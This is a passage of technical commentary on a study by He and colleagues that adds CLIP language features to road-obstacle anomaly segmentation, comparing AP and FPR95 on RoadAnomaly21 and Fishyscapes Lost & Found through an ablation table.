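He and colleagues report that the average FPR95 over the first three datasets fell from 9.3% to 5.7%. Nearly all of this drop comes from RoadAnomaly21. Even there, language may not be necessary, because ODIN had an FPR95 of 3.6% on that dataset with the same network design. ODIN alters the image slightly to make the network more confident, then uses the maximum softmax probability. However, it did very badly on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, with an FPR95 of 81.1%.

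On Lost & Found, adding the language information raised AP by more than 23 points but almost doubled the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). This means about 31 false-positive pixels for every true positive at that recall, up from 16 but far below the 177 for dropout in SegmentMeIfYouCan. The ablation on these images shows why false positives increased.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
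| Mask2Anomaly | 46.0% | 4.4% |
| With hand-written text and a simple alignment | 60.1% | 13.4% |
| With the new alignment module | 64.0% | 9.2% |
| With learned text | 69.7% | 9.2% |
| With the whole-image comparison | 69.5% | 8.4% |

The first use of language tripled FPR95, and later improvements only partly reversed this. A plausible reason is that some obstacles resemble a known class in CLIP's representation too. A grey box that matches "road" or "wall" would lose part of its outlier score, as the strange cloud does, and detecting it would require a lower threshold.

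He and colleagues set the three weights by hand after trying several datasets, which they call a limitation. In their example maps, trees and other vegetation have far fewer high scores than before. The region measures changed less. On RoadAnomaly21, the average share of a flagged region that lies on a real object rose from 45.7% to 50.1%, so about half of an average flagged region is still ordinary scenery.
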